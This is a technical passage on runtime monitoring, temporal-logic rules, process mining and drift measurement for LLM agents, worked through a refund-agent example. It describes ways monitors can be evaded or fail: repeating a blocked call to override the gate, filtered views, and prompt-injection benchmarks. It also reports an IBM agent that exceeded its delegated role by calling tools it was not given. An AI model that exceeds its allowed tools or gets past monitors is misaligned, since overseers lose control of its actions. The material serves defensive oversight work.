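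Software can build such a monitor automatically from an LTL formula. It constructs one state machine that tracks whether the run can still satisfy the rule and another that tracks whether the run can still break it. The monitor reports a final verdict at the first event that rules out either possibility. In the worst case, the combined machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but Bauer and colleagues found that the monitors for 54 formulas from real specifications had about as many states as the formulas had symbols. These machines handle rules without data, whereas the refund rule also needs the list of approved orders, which can grow during the run.

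### When a verdict can arrive

The timing of a verdict depends on the kind of rule:

| Rule | Possible verdicts during the run | Verdict at the end if still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 without earlier approval | Violated or undecided | Satisfied |
| The agent notifies the customer at some point | Satisfied or undecided | Violated |
| The agent notifies the customer after every refund | Undecided | Violated if a notification is outstanding, otherwise satisfied |
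| The agent notifies the customer within an hour of every refund | Violated or undecided | Violated if a notification is outstanding, otherwise satisfied |

A prohibition is a "safety property", a technical term unrelated to harm, because any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable event. A requirement that something happen at least once is a "co-safety property", because any run that meets it does so at an identifiable event. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) gives the example of a monitor that waits for one particular event and can report only "satisfied" or "undecided" while the system runs.

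No monitor can decide whether an agent notifies the customer after every refund if the run never ends. Whatever has happened so far, the agent may still send all the outstanding notifications, or it may pay another refund and never notify the customer. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) makes this argument for the general pattern in which every request needs an acknowledgement.

Bauer and colleagues call a series of events "ugly" if no further events can lead to a verdict, and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly series. A series can be undecided without being ugly, as *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) stresses. For example, the refund rule is undecided after the lookup, but an unapproved refund would still settle it. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) show that all safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, along with some other rules,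 but that LTL can also express rules that are not. Of 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of software specifications, 43 or 44 (Bauer and colleagues give both numbers) could never produce a verdict on an endless run.

An operator can avoid the problem by adding a deadline. If the notification is due within an hour, the monitor can report a violation once the hour has passed, while the session is still open. The other solution is to define when a session ends and decide then whether the agent has met the remaining rules. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) remind the agent of outstanding obligations at the end of the session and count any that it still doesn't meet as violations. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks the call that ends the task until the agent has finished what the procedure requires. If a customer can resume a chat the next day,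 the number of violations depends partly on when the operator considers the session over.

### Why one trace can't settle a failure rate

An LTL formula divides all possible traces into those that obey it and those that break it. The requirement "the agent breaks the approval rule in fewer than 1% of runs" is of a different kind, because it concerns the probabilities of traces:

Pr[τ breaks φ] < 0.01, where τ is a trace drawn from the agent's distribution

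An agent that breaks the rule in 0.5% of its runs and one that breaks it in 5% can each produce a trace that obeys the rule or one that violates it. Even a clear violation therefore doesn't show that an agent fails a requirement limiting how often it breaks the rule. The monitor gives one verdict per run, so an operator needs many runs to estimate the violation rate, and the number needed grows quickly as violations become rarer.

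Past-time linear temporal logic (LTL) has no arithmetic, as *SoK* (2026) notes, so it can't calculate the failure rate from the monitor's verdicts. An alarm for too many failures in a rolling window needs a logic with counting or a language for processing streams of numbers. The alarm reports the share of failures observed in that window, which can exceed 1% by chance even if the agent's underlying failure rate is lower.

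A monitor that reads one trace at a time can't check a rule that compares runs, such as "Two customers with identical orders get the same decision." Such a rule is a hyperproperty, a property of sets of traces. Elkoussy and Perez list hyperproperties among what AgentLTL cannot express.

### AgentLTL's compliance score

AgentLTL combines tests of individual tool calls with the LTLf operators. The tests cover whether the agent called a tool, how often, with which arguments and with what result. Quantifiers range over values in the trace, such as every file that the agent opened. Each rule κ_i has a weight w_i, and the compliance score is:

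C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

For their benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez generate the rules automatically from each task's gold trace, in six layers. The last column shows one possible rule of each kind for a $250 refund:

| Layer | Weight | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice of branch | 2 | Calls the approval tool and not the automatic-approval tool |
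| 2. Arguments taken from the request | 1.5 | Looks up the order number that the customer gave |
| 3. Order of the whole sequence | 4 | L, P, A, R and N occur in that order |
| 4. Order of pairs | 3 | Approval comes before the refund |
| 5. Number of calls | 3 | Pays exactly one refund |
| 6. Exact arguments, including calculated values | 1 | Pays exactly $250 |

Under these six rules, an agent that pays without calling either approval tool breaks the rules in layers 1, 3 and 4 and scores 1 − 9/14.5, or 0.38. An agent that gets approval but pays $2,500 breaks only the rule in layer 6 and scores 0.93. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight because in their arithmetic tasks one early mistake makes all the later values wrong. These weights would suit payments poorly, so a shop would have to set its own.

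The benchmark has 12 kinds of workflow, such as loops and branches, with between 2 and 50 required tool calls. Seven models each had 360 runs in every setting. In the baseline setting, the software only scored the finished trace. With "block-and-warn", it stopped a violating call and told the agent which rule the call broke. With "soft-block", it did the same but ended the run after three violations of one rule. The average compliance scores were:

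| Model | Baseline | Block with a warning | Forced termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning raised the scores of five of the seven models by 6 to 27 points. The agent learned what was wrong while it could still correct it, and the warnings also kept some models working when they would otherwise have stopped early. The two models that did worse had the highest baseline scores, so they had less to gain. Elkoussy and Perez have no firm explanation for the drops, and the smaller drop, 1.3 points, may be due to chance.

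Forced termination prevents the agent from recovering or carrying out the remaining steps, so the agent also breaks the rules that require those steps. Elkoussy and Perez write that this setting was the worst for four of the seven models, but in their scores it was the worst for only three: Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

Block-and-warn lets a blocked call through if the agent immediately repeats it with the same arguments, because the software treats the repeat as a deliberate override. Models seldom did this in the experiment, but an agent pressed by an insistent customer might, and the $250 would then be paid out.

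In the baseline setting, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of its runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the order of the whole sequence.

### What the monitor has to see

A monitor seldom receives the full trace. The operator may remove customers' messages for privacy, or the monitor may only accept a few true-or-false fields. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an exact condition for when the remaining information is sufficient. AgenticRV, the system described there, connects different monitors to one agent and gives each its own view of the events. Let obs(τ) be the monitor's view of trace τ, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for that trace under the rule. The view is sufficient if, for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur:

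obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

If a monitor receives the same information from two traces that need different answers, any monitor limited to that information will get at least one of them wrong. For example, if the operator removes the order numbers, the two runs of the refund agent in the earlier table become identical.

Ferrando tested this with scripted runs of an agent that responds to computer incidents and needs approval before it reports one. With the full view, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests to send a report and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, an approval for one incident allowed a report on another. When the temporal monitor received only the reporting tool's events and not the approvals, it blocked both safe requests.

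Filtering can also make an event seem more recent than it is. For example, a rule may require an approval within the last six events. The monitor counts only the events it receives, so if the operator filters out harmless diagnostic calls, an old approval looks recent.

### Attempts and completed actions

When a monitor blocks a refund, the agent has attempted the payment but no money has moved. A monitor that treats the attempt as a violation will report "violated" for the rest of the run, because its verdicts are final. If the software blocks every call while the verdict is "violated", the agent can't pay the refund even after it gets approval. Resetting the monitor after each blocked call is a poor remedy because it also erases earlier approvals. Ferrando's solution is a gate that checks whether the current call is acceptable given the actions the agent has completed, with a separate record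 of all attempts for the audit.

Measuring drift also requires separating attempted violations from completed ones. Suppose the refund agent had no gate during its evaluation and has one in deployment. Completed violations fall to zero, but the agent may be attempting unapproved refunds at least as often as before. To find out whether the agent's own behaviour has changed, an operator should compare attempts in evaluation with attempts in deployment. The first attempt in each run is the safest to use, because a blocked call and its warning affect what the agent does afterwards.

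Ferrando proves that a gate keeps every completed action within the rule under four assumptions:

1. Every action passes through the gate. A second payment tool without a gate would break this assumption.
2. The gate handles one action at a time and knows everything the agent has already completed. Otherwise, with a limit of $300 per customer, two simultaneous refunds of $200 could both pass because neither is complete when the gate checks the other.
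3. The gate has to approve each action before it happens, and it rejects every action that would break the rule. A mistake in the formula or an insufficient view can violate this assumption.
4. A rejection really stops the action, and so does a failure of the monitor. Some systems let a call through if the monitor doesn't answer in time.

The proof is by induction. The run starts with no completed actions and therefore no violations, and each action the gate releases leaves the record free of violations.

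Keeping an agent within the rules doesn't ensure that it finishes its work. Dantas and colleagues cite a τ-bench study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. When Xiao and colleagues tested gemini-2.5-flash on customer-service procedures, their monitor raised the share of forbidden requests handled correctly from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests barely changed, from 91% to 90%. This monitor's rejection messages can name the missing step, which may explain part of the difference between the two results, but the studies also used different tasks and rules.

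### Comparing violation rates rule by rule

A monitor measures drift when it applies the same rules to the evaluation traces and the deployment traces. Xiao and colleagues designed their system so that one set of rules can block live calls and score recorded runs. The checker contains no language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. Both sets of traces have to be checked against the same version of the rules, because the monitor is part of the configuration and people or the agent itself can change it.

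For each rule i, the operator calculates the change in the violation rate:

Δ_i = (violating runs / runs to which rule i applies, in deployment) − (the same ratio in the evaluation)

The denominator matters because a run without a large refund satisfies the approval rule automatically. Suppose a weaker version of the refund agent produced these results:

| Rule | Evaluation (1,000 runs) | Deployment (10,000 runs) | Change |
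|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a refund above $100 | 12 of 600 (2%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | +3 points |
| Policy check before every refund | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | −2 points |
| Notification after every refund | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 0 |

The deployed agent is more than twice as likely to skip a required approval. As a share of all runs, however, these violations fell from 1.2% to 1%, because fewer customers had large orders. Total violations also fell, from 52 to 30 per 1,000 runs. By either measure, the agent would appear to have improved.

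A compliance rate can also mislead when it counts answers that the rule doesn't apply to. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule that every name or number in an agent's answer must appear in a tool's output. A stricter prompt raised compliance, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals, which pass because they contain nothing to check.

One frequently broken rule can also hide changes in how often an agent breaks the others. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs from τ²-bench against 37 rules. In 97% to 99% of its successful runs, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. The share of these runs with at least one violation could therefore hardly have risen, even if the agent had begun to break a more important rule.

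Xiao and colleagues also applied one set of rules to recorded runs from 23 models, and the violation rates varied widely. The rules can therefore distinguish between agents, although this test compared different models rather than one agent over time. False alarms affected fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models but 4.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. A difference of a few percentage points in violation rate between two agents may therefore partly reflect how well the rules fit each agent's way of working, so an operator should read a sample of the flagged traces before concluding that the agent has drifted.

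### Drift that breaks no rule

A rule reduces each trace to one of two final verdicts, so a violation rate changes only if probability moves from obeying traces to violating ones or back. If P and Q are the trace distributions of the evaluated and deployed agents, then:

|P(τ breaks φ) − Q(τ breaks φ)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The total variation distance between the agents is therefore at least the difference in their violation rates. It can be larger, as with the refund agent that seeks approval for every order, where the distance is 0.4 but the violation rate of the approval rule is still zero.

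An operator can make some of this drift visible by monitoring formulas that describe the agent's normal behaviour without requiring it, such as:

G ∀o ∀a [(Refund(o, a) ∧ a ≤ 100) → ¬O Approval(o)]

This formula requires small refunds to go out without approval. Among runs with small refunds, it would hold for every evaluation run and no deployment run. AgentLTL has a severity level that only logs a warning, which suits this kind of formula because nobody would want to block a needless approval. Each additional formula divides the traces more finely, but k formulas can distinguish at most 2ᵏ groups and cannot detect a change within a group. Someone also has to think of the relevant formula in advance, whereas measuring the distance between logs can reveal unexpected changes in the recorded activities.

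## What should the specification say and the log record?

Someone has to supply the specification for an alignment or a monitor, and which one they choose can decide whether an agent appears to have drifted. For the refund agent, an operator could start from the shop's written refund policy, the agent's system prompt, the gold traces for the evaluation tasks, or the agent's own traces from its evaluation.

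A written policy stays the same when the agent changes, so it suits comparisons between versions. But people usually write policies for other people, and an instruction such as "make sure the order qualifies" doesn't specify which tool calls would satisfy it. A system prompt is closer to what the agent received, but a developer who edits the prompt changes both the agent and the standard used to check it. If the edit deletes the approval rule and the operator then derives a new list of rules from the prompt, the check for unapproved refunds disappears too.

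Software can automatically turn gold traces, which contain exact arguments, into rules, but the rules may overlap. In the benchmark by Elkoussy and Perez, rules about the order of pairs of calls accounted for 55% to 77% of the weight that agents lost. These rules tended to fail on the same traces as the rules about the whole sequence, so one misplaced call lowers the score twice.

No expert has to write evaluation traces, and they record what the agent did, including its mistakes. A specification derived from them can show whether the deployed agent behaves like the evaluated one, but not whether either agent follows the shop's policy.

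### Rules extracted from prompts

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to list the rules in an agent's system prompt and tool descriptions. For an airline's customer-service agent, it produced 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. AgentPex then makes further language model calls to score traces against the rules, for about two cents each trace.

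AgentPex checked 424 traces from τ²-bench, produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%) of its 58 traces with a perfect benchmark score. Many of these violations were probably minor. Claude broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message 449 times, across 128 of its 140 traces. o4-mini never broke that rule, but it was the only model that changed customers' accounts without first verifying their identity. It did so seven times, a more serious fault that a simple count of violations would hide.

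The figures also depend on whether AgentPex extracted the right rules. Sharma and colleagues checked this by hand on small samples from the telecom tasks:

| Check | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the extracted rule appear in the prompt? | 10 rules | 9 fully correct, 1 without its condition |
| Did the extraction capture this part of the prompt? | 10 passages | 9 captured, 1 formatting instruction missed |
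| Is the reported violation real? | 13 violations | All 13 real |

Nine of ten rules were correct, which is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. All 13 reported violations were real, which is compatible with up to about 23% of reports being false. The researchers checked only two traces that AgentPex had judged compliant, so they learned almost nothing about how many violations it misses. Two other language models mostly agreed with the human judgements, but they were given the same few items.

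A missing condition can make an unchanged agent appear to drift. If the extraction turned "refunds above $100 need approval" into "refunds need approval", every small refund correctly issued without approval would count as a violation. The violation rate would then rise whenever customers requested more small refunds.

AgentPex can also put one instruction into two lists of rules and penalise the same mistake twice. Its scores may vary between runs because the model that extracts the rules and judges the traces ran at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers did not measure this variation. An operator comparing two versions should therefore extract the rules once, have a person correct them, and apply the same list to the logs of both versions.

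### From evaluation traces to a process

Process discovery is the part of process mining that builds a reference process from an event log. Many methods begin with a directly-follows graph, which has a node for each activity and an arrow from one activity to another if the second comes immediately after the first in at least one trace. If the evaluation had 1,000 refunds, 600 with approval and 400 without, the graph would have these arrows:

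| Arrow | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| L → P | 1,000 |
| P → A | 600 |
| P → R | 400 |
| A → R | 600 |
| R → N | 1,000 |

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn such a graph into a state machine for checking agents:

1. Arrange all the traces in a tree, so that traces with the same beginning share a branch.
2. Merge all the nodes that the same activity leads to.
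3. Delete any transition that occurred only once in the log, unless it is the only way to continue.

The resulting machine has one state per activity plus a starting state. For twelve public datasets of agent traces, the machines had only 7 to 43 states and took less than a second to build. The merging lets a machine accept runs that nobody has observed. If an agent searched, edited and searched again, the machine contains a loop and allows any number of further edits and searches.

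A process derived from too few traces will lack some legitimate transitions. Let r be the number of transitions, p the share of traces that contain the rarest one, and δ the acceptable chance of missing any. Cho and colleagues show that this many independent traces are enough:

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

The refund process has six transitions, counting the start. If the rarest appears in 1% of runs, 479 traces give at least a 95% chance of observing all six. In practice the method needs somewhat more traces, because its third step deletes most transitions that occurred only once.

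The inductive miner, a widely used discovery method, also starts from the directly-follows graph but produces a structured process with sequences, choices, parallel steps and loops:

1. Build the graph from the log.
2. Look for a cut, which is a way to divide the activities into groups that form a sequence, a choice, parallel branches or a loop.
3. Divide every trace in the same way, which produces a smaller log for each group.
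4. Repeat the procedure on each smaller log until only single activities remain.
5. If no cut fits, use a fallback. The loosest is a "flower model", which allows any activities in any order.

Every arrow in the refund graph points forwards, so the miner finds the sequence L, P, A, R, N. The smaller log for A contains 600 approvals and 400 empty traces, so the miner makes approval optional. The resulting process is the same one an analyst would have drawn by hand.

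*Process Discovery using Inductive Miner and Decomposition*, a 2016 guide to the method, lists as one of its main advantages that the mined process can always reproduce the traces in the log. The evaluation log will therefore have a fitness of 1 however loose the process is. Because the process must reproduce every trace, a single mistake can also change it. If 999 small refunds go L-P-R-N and one goes L-R-P-N, the graph has arrows from P to R and from R to P. The miner then treats the policy check and the refund as parallel steps, so a deployed agent that always issues the refund before checking the policy gets a perfect fitness score.

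*Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to ignore arrows that are rare compared with the most frequent one at the same activity. But frequency alone can't distinguish a mistake from a legitimate route that customers seldom need.

In *Imposing Rules in Process Discovery*, Norouzifar, Dees and van der Aalst (2024) instead let an expert add rules, and their version of the miner rejects cuts that conflict with them. A rule that the policy check must precede the refund would exclude the parallel cut in the example. They developed the method partly for claims at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, where the ordinary miner had produced a process that allowed many activities before the agency received the claim. However, if the rules exclude every cut, the software ignores them at that step, so an analyst still has to check the final process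 against the rules.

According to *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (Alman, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), discovering a process from logs is unlikely on its own to produce a complete and accurate specification, because logs contain noise, rare behaviour and systematic mistakes. The paper suggests using the discovered process as a first draft. An analyst can begin with an outline and add valid but uncommon routes, or begin with everything in the log and remove what the agent should not do.

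### Tight and loose specifications

A tighter specification catches more real changes but also flags more harmless new solutions. How tight it is depends partly on how it treats behaviour it doesn't mention. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) calls a full process description "closed" because it forbids everything it doesn't include. DECLARE, a rule-based language for describing processes, is "open" because it allows everything the rules don't forbid.

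Pesic and van der Aalst introduced DECLARE as a set of templates, so that an analyst can choose a rule without writing temporal logic. Three rules for the refund agent could be:

| DECLARE rule | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| precedence(P, R) | No refund happens before a policy check | ¬R W P |
| response(R, N) | A notification follows every refund | G(R → F N) |
| at-most(R) | The agent pays no more than once | G(R → ¬X F R) |

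The operator W ("weak until") means that the first condition holds until the second event occurs, or for the whole run if that event never occurs. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives the first two formulas in general form, along with stricter templates. One of these, alternate precedence, would require a new policy check before each refund, whereas precedence allows two refunds after a single check.

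The full refund process and the three rules give quite different results for the same $40 order. F stands for a new fraud check and S for store credit:

| Trace | What happened | Fitness with the full process | DECLARE rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-P-F-R-N | Adds a fraud check | 0.89 | None |
| L-P-R-R-N | Pays twice | 0.89 | at-most(R) |
| P-R-N | Finds the order through the policy tool | 0.86 | None |
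| L-R-N | Skips the policy check | 0.86 | precedence(P, R) |
| L-P-S-N | Gives store credit instead of money | 0.75 | None |

The full process gives a harmless fraud check the same score as a double payment. The three rules distinguish the two, but they don't detect the switch to store credit, because a run without a refund satisfies them all.

In an example with real agents, Cho and colleagues built one state machine from the τ²-bench traces of four language models. It replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000, which they take as evidence that the harness shapes the order of steps more than the model does. This result is less surprising given that the machine was built from all four models' traces. It does show that an operator using this machine could swap one of these models for another without any change in fitness.

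Alman and colleagues combine both kinds of specification. Each part covers its own list of activities and ignores the rest, and a trace passes if it satisfies every part. The shop could fix the exact order of the policy check, approval and refund while letting the agent search freely. Adding a fraud check would then raise no alarm, but neither would issuing store credit, so the operator should separately list any activity that no part covers.

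DECLARE rules can also come from traces, because discovery tools can measure how often each possible rule holds in a log. *Detection of statistically significant differences between process variants through declarative rules* (2021) uses such rules to compare two versions of a process. In the refund example, discovery could find the rule that small refunds go out without approval, which someone writing formulas by hand would have to think of themselves. The drawback is that this approach requires many tests. With 20 activities, each template that relates two activities in order produces 380 possible rules, and a single change can break several of them.

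### Merging and splitting activities

An analyst has to decide which events count as the same activity before running any of these methods. The next table shows the alignment fitness of four refund runs under four sets of labels. In the last three columns, the analyst drops failed calls and gives the old and new search tools the same label.

| Run | One label per tool | Grouped by purpose | Also split at $100 | Lookup and policy check merged |
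|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $250 without approval | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Finds a $40 order with a new search tool | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries a $40 payment after a timeout | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks up a $40 order twice and skips the policy check | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Under the first set of labels, both harmless runs are penalised, but the unapproved payment gets a perfect score. Splitting refunds at $100 reverses this. If the analyst merges the lookup with the policy check, perhaps because both only read data, all four runs look correct.

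A good way to choose the labels is to start from the faults that matter and check that the labels can distinguish them. For a system of several agents, this may mean recording which agent made each call. Fitness is a poor guide to the choice. Cho and colleagues tried several levels of detail, and fitness was at least 0.999 on every dataset at every level.

### IBM's 290 runs of one calculation

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, a study from IBM Research, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a small calculator application 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The application had three agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B. The Decomposer broke expressions into steps, the Calculator had tools for arithmetic, and the Project Manager coordinated the other two. The researchers labelled each activity with both the agent's name and the tool's name, then applied process discovery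 to the log.

In most of the runs, the Project Manager called the arithmetic tools itself, although its instructions were only to delegate and the developers had not explicitly given it any tools. If the log had labelled these calls "addition" rather than "Project Manager: addition", for example, the runs would have looked normal. The log also showed the Calculator using a tool for parentheses when the sum had none, because the model sometimes added its own.

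The researchers wanted to separate variation that a developer intended from variation that arose by accident. At one branch in the discovered process, either the Calculator or the Project Manager added after the Calculator had divided. The researchers described this branch in a sentence and asked a language model to find a matching instruction in the application's code. It found an instruction to multiply and divide before adding, so the order of operations was intended. Nothing in the code explained why the agent sometimes changed, so that variation was unintended.

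To correct the fault, Fournier and colleagues first gave the Project Manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but it still called some. They then made its instructions and the task description stricter, after which only the Calculator used the tools.

The study also shows that many runs of an application can yield too little data about a single branch. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached the branch after division. The researchers would have needed 418 more runs of the whole application to have a 95% chance of seeing an alternative that occurs at that branch 1% of the time. They studied one simple sum and examined one branch closely, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't estimate how often agents exceed their roles in practice.

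### What a log has to record

A carefully written rule is of little use if the log doesn't record the events it refers to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested this mainly on recordings from two security benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.

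The researchers wrote five general rules that require approval before an agent deletes something, switches off a protection, pays money, sends data out, or changes the settings of a device or system. When they replayed GPT-4o's recorded AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On STAC, where they used the MonPoly monitor, the rules flagged 71.8% of the chains. A false-alarm rate of 29% is too high for blocking actions automatically, though a person could review the flagged runs.

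The weak result comes mostly from the recordings. In temporal logic, the rule about deletions is:

G ∀o [Delete(o) → O Approval(o)]

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so O Approval(o) is always false and the rule reduces to G ∀o ¬Delete(o), which forbids all deletions. A list of forbidden words in tool names would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, where honest customers also transfer money, the five rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs. None of the recordings had real timestamps, so no rule could require an approval from the last 24 hours.

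The researchers then tried a rule that used information the logs did contain. It flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the customer's account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced the false-alarm rate in the banking tasks from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%. Those false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

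The results here also depended on how the tools were labelled. The researchers sorted tools into types by keywords in their names, and at first the keyword "ack", meant to catch acknowledgements, also matched unrelated Slack tools. Fixing this and a similar error raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%. Across four ways of sorting the tools, the detection rate ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the false alarm rate from 26.0% to 43.9%.

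To make rules about history possible, the researchers propose recording twelve fields for each event. In the refund example, these would allow the following checks:

| Fields | What a rule could check |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Whether the approval is recent enough |
| actor, tool, action | Who made the call, with which tool, and what kind of action it was |
| object, recipient | Whether the approval and refund concern the same order, and who gets the money |
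| source, trust_domain | Where a value came from, and whether that source is a trusted one |
| approval_id | Which approval covers which refund |
| session_id | Whether the events belong to the same session |
| state_before, state_after | Whether the call really changed the order |

The refund rule also needs the amount, which has no field in the list. Each trace should also include the hash of the configuration manifest, so that an operator measuring drift can tell which version of the agent produced it.

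Adding a field to the log doesn't guarantee that a run will produce anything to record in it. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, so the user can't approve an action that the agent proposes later. In τ-bench, where the agent and customer talk for several turns, 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before a call that changes data. To compare approvals in evaluation and deployment, an operator therefore needs an evaluation in which someone can give or refuse them.

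The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls for common trace formats and distinguishes evidence that supports an agent's conclusion from steps that merely influenced it. An ordered list of tool calls can't show that distinction. The log must also be trustworthy, because a rule about past events can be no more reliable than the record of them. The log can also include visible reasoning to help explain deviations, but rules should not depend on it, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

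### Testing the specification with known changes

An operator can find out what a specification detects by making known changes to traces:

1. Set aside some evaluation traces before building the specification. Run it on them and read every trace that it flags, to separate false alarms from real mistakes in the evaluation.
2. Copy the remaining correct traces and put one fault in each copy. Delete the policy check, move the approval to after the refund, change the order number on the approval, or add a second payment.
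3. Make another set of copies with harmless changes, such as a new search tool or an extra fraud check.
4. Count how many copies the specification flags for each kind of change.

The test faults should be small. Cho and colleagues tested their state machines on random traces and on real traces with the steps shuffled. The machines rejected all of the random traces and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones on the datasets tested, but a drifting agent is unlikely to shuffle all its steps. Deleting only the notification from a refund trace would be a harder test. Their machines would accept the shortened trace because they allow a run to end in any state.

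Pairs of traces that differ in one detail are useful for checking what a rule means. One rule in the MonPoly study allowed data to leave the system only if the user had consented within the last 24 hours. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent, rejected one after 48 hours, and accepted another once the user had consented again. The study also compared four monitoring programs on the STAC chains, and all four flagged the same 347. This is good evidence that the software applied the rules correctly, but the programs would also produce matching results if a rule were badly chosen.

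Edited traces take little work to make, but they can be unrealistic because a real agent reacts to what has happened. If a payment fails, it may apologise, try again or ask for help. The operator should also change the configuration of a test copy, for example by deleting the approval rule from its prompt, and run the evaluation tasks again. Somebody has to read a sample of the new traces before they are used to test the specification, because the agent may still ask for approval, in which case the traces contain nothing for the specification to detect.

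If the specification flags every one of 60 different faulty runs, the operator can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. Some changes, such as needless approvals, break no rule. For these, the operator can run the seeded traces through a comparison of the two logs and check whether the distance between them rises.

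## Did the agent change, or did its inputs and memory?

When two logs differ, the operator still has to find out why. The fall in approvals from 60% to 20% of refunds could have at least two causes. Customers may be returning fewer expensive goods, so that only 20% of orders exceed $100, and the agent is correctly seeking approval for all of them. Or the orders may be the same as in the evaluation, and the agent now seeks approval for only a third of the large ones, paying out 400 large refunds per 1,000 runs without approval. Both cases produce the same 200 L-P-A-R-N traces and 800 L-P-R-N traces per 1,000 runs.

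### Comparing orders of the same size

| Per 1,000 runs | Evaluation | Fewer large orders | Agent skips approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large orders | 600 | 200 | 600 |
| Approvals | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Approvals as a share of all runs | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Approvals as a share of large orders | 100% | 100% | 33% |

A stratified comparison divides the runs into groups with similar inputs and compares the agents within each group. Here the groups are large and small orders, and the approval rate for large orders distinguishes between the two explanations.

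Often both causes operate at once. Let p_s and q_s be the shares of group s in the evaluation and in deployment, and let a_s and b_s be the approval rates in that group. The total change is then:

Σ(q_s b_s − p_s a_s) = Σ(q_s − p_s)a_s + Σ q_s(b_s − a_s)

The first sum on the right is the effect of the new mix of orders, and the second is the effect of the agent's new behaviour. If large orders fall to 40% of the mix and the agent seeks approval for half of them, each sum is −20 percentage points. This split isn't unique, because weighting the change in behaviour by the old mix instead gives −30 points for behaviour and −10 for the mix. The approval rates within each group don't depend on this choice, so they are safer to report.

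The groups also have to reflect the inputs that affect the agent's decisions. If more customers with large orders now insist that a manager has already agreed, the approval rate for large orders could fall even though the agent is unchanged.

### Reweighting the evaluation

With many characteristics, such as order size, language, product and the customer's tone, most groups become too small to compare separately. Reweighting instead estimates how the evaluated agent would have behaved on the deployed mix. Each evaluation run gets the weight:

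w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the evaluation and in deployment. If large orders fall from 60% to 20% of inputs, each large order counts as a third of a run and each small order as two runs. The 600 approvals in the evaluation then count as 200, for a predicted approval rate of 20%. A deployed rate of 20% matches this and gives no sign of drift. If the mix hasn't changed, all the weights are 1, the prediction stays at 60%, and the deployed rate of 20% is 40 points below it.

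Large weights make the estimate unreliable. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 evaluation runs had large orders, but half the deployed orders are large. Those 10 runs each get a weight of 50, and by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the evaluation contains about as much information as 40 equally weighted runs.

Reweighting fails for inputs that the evaluation never included, because p(x) is zero. If 10% of deployed requests are in a foreign currency and no evaluation request was, the evaluated agent's approval rate on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. Its overall rate on deployed requests could then fall anywhere in a range of 10 percentage points, however many runs the operator has on other requests. Only running the evaluated agent on foreign-currency requests would narrow that range.

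### Giving both agents the same inputs

The simplest way to hold the inputs constant is for the operator to send the deployed agent the same test prompts every day, so a change in its answers can't come from a change in customers. However, the test covers only those prompts, and if each one starts a new session, it misses anything that builds up over a long session.

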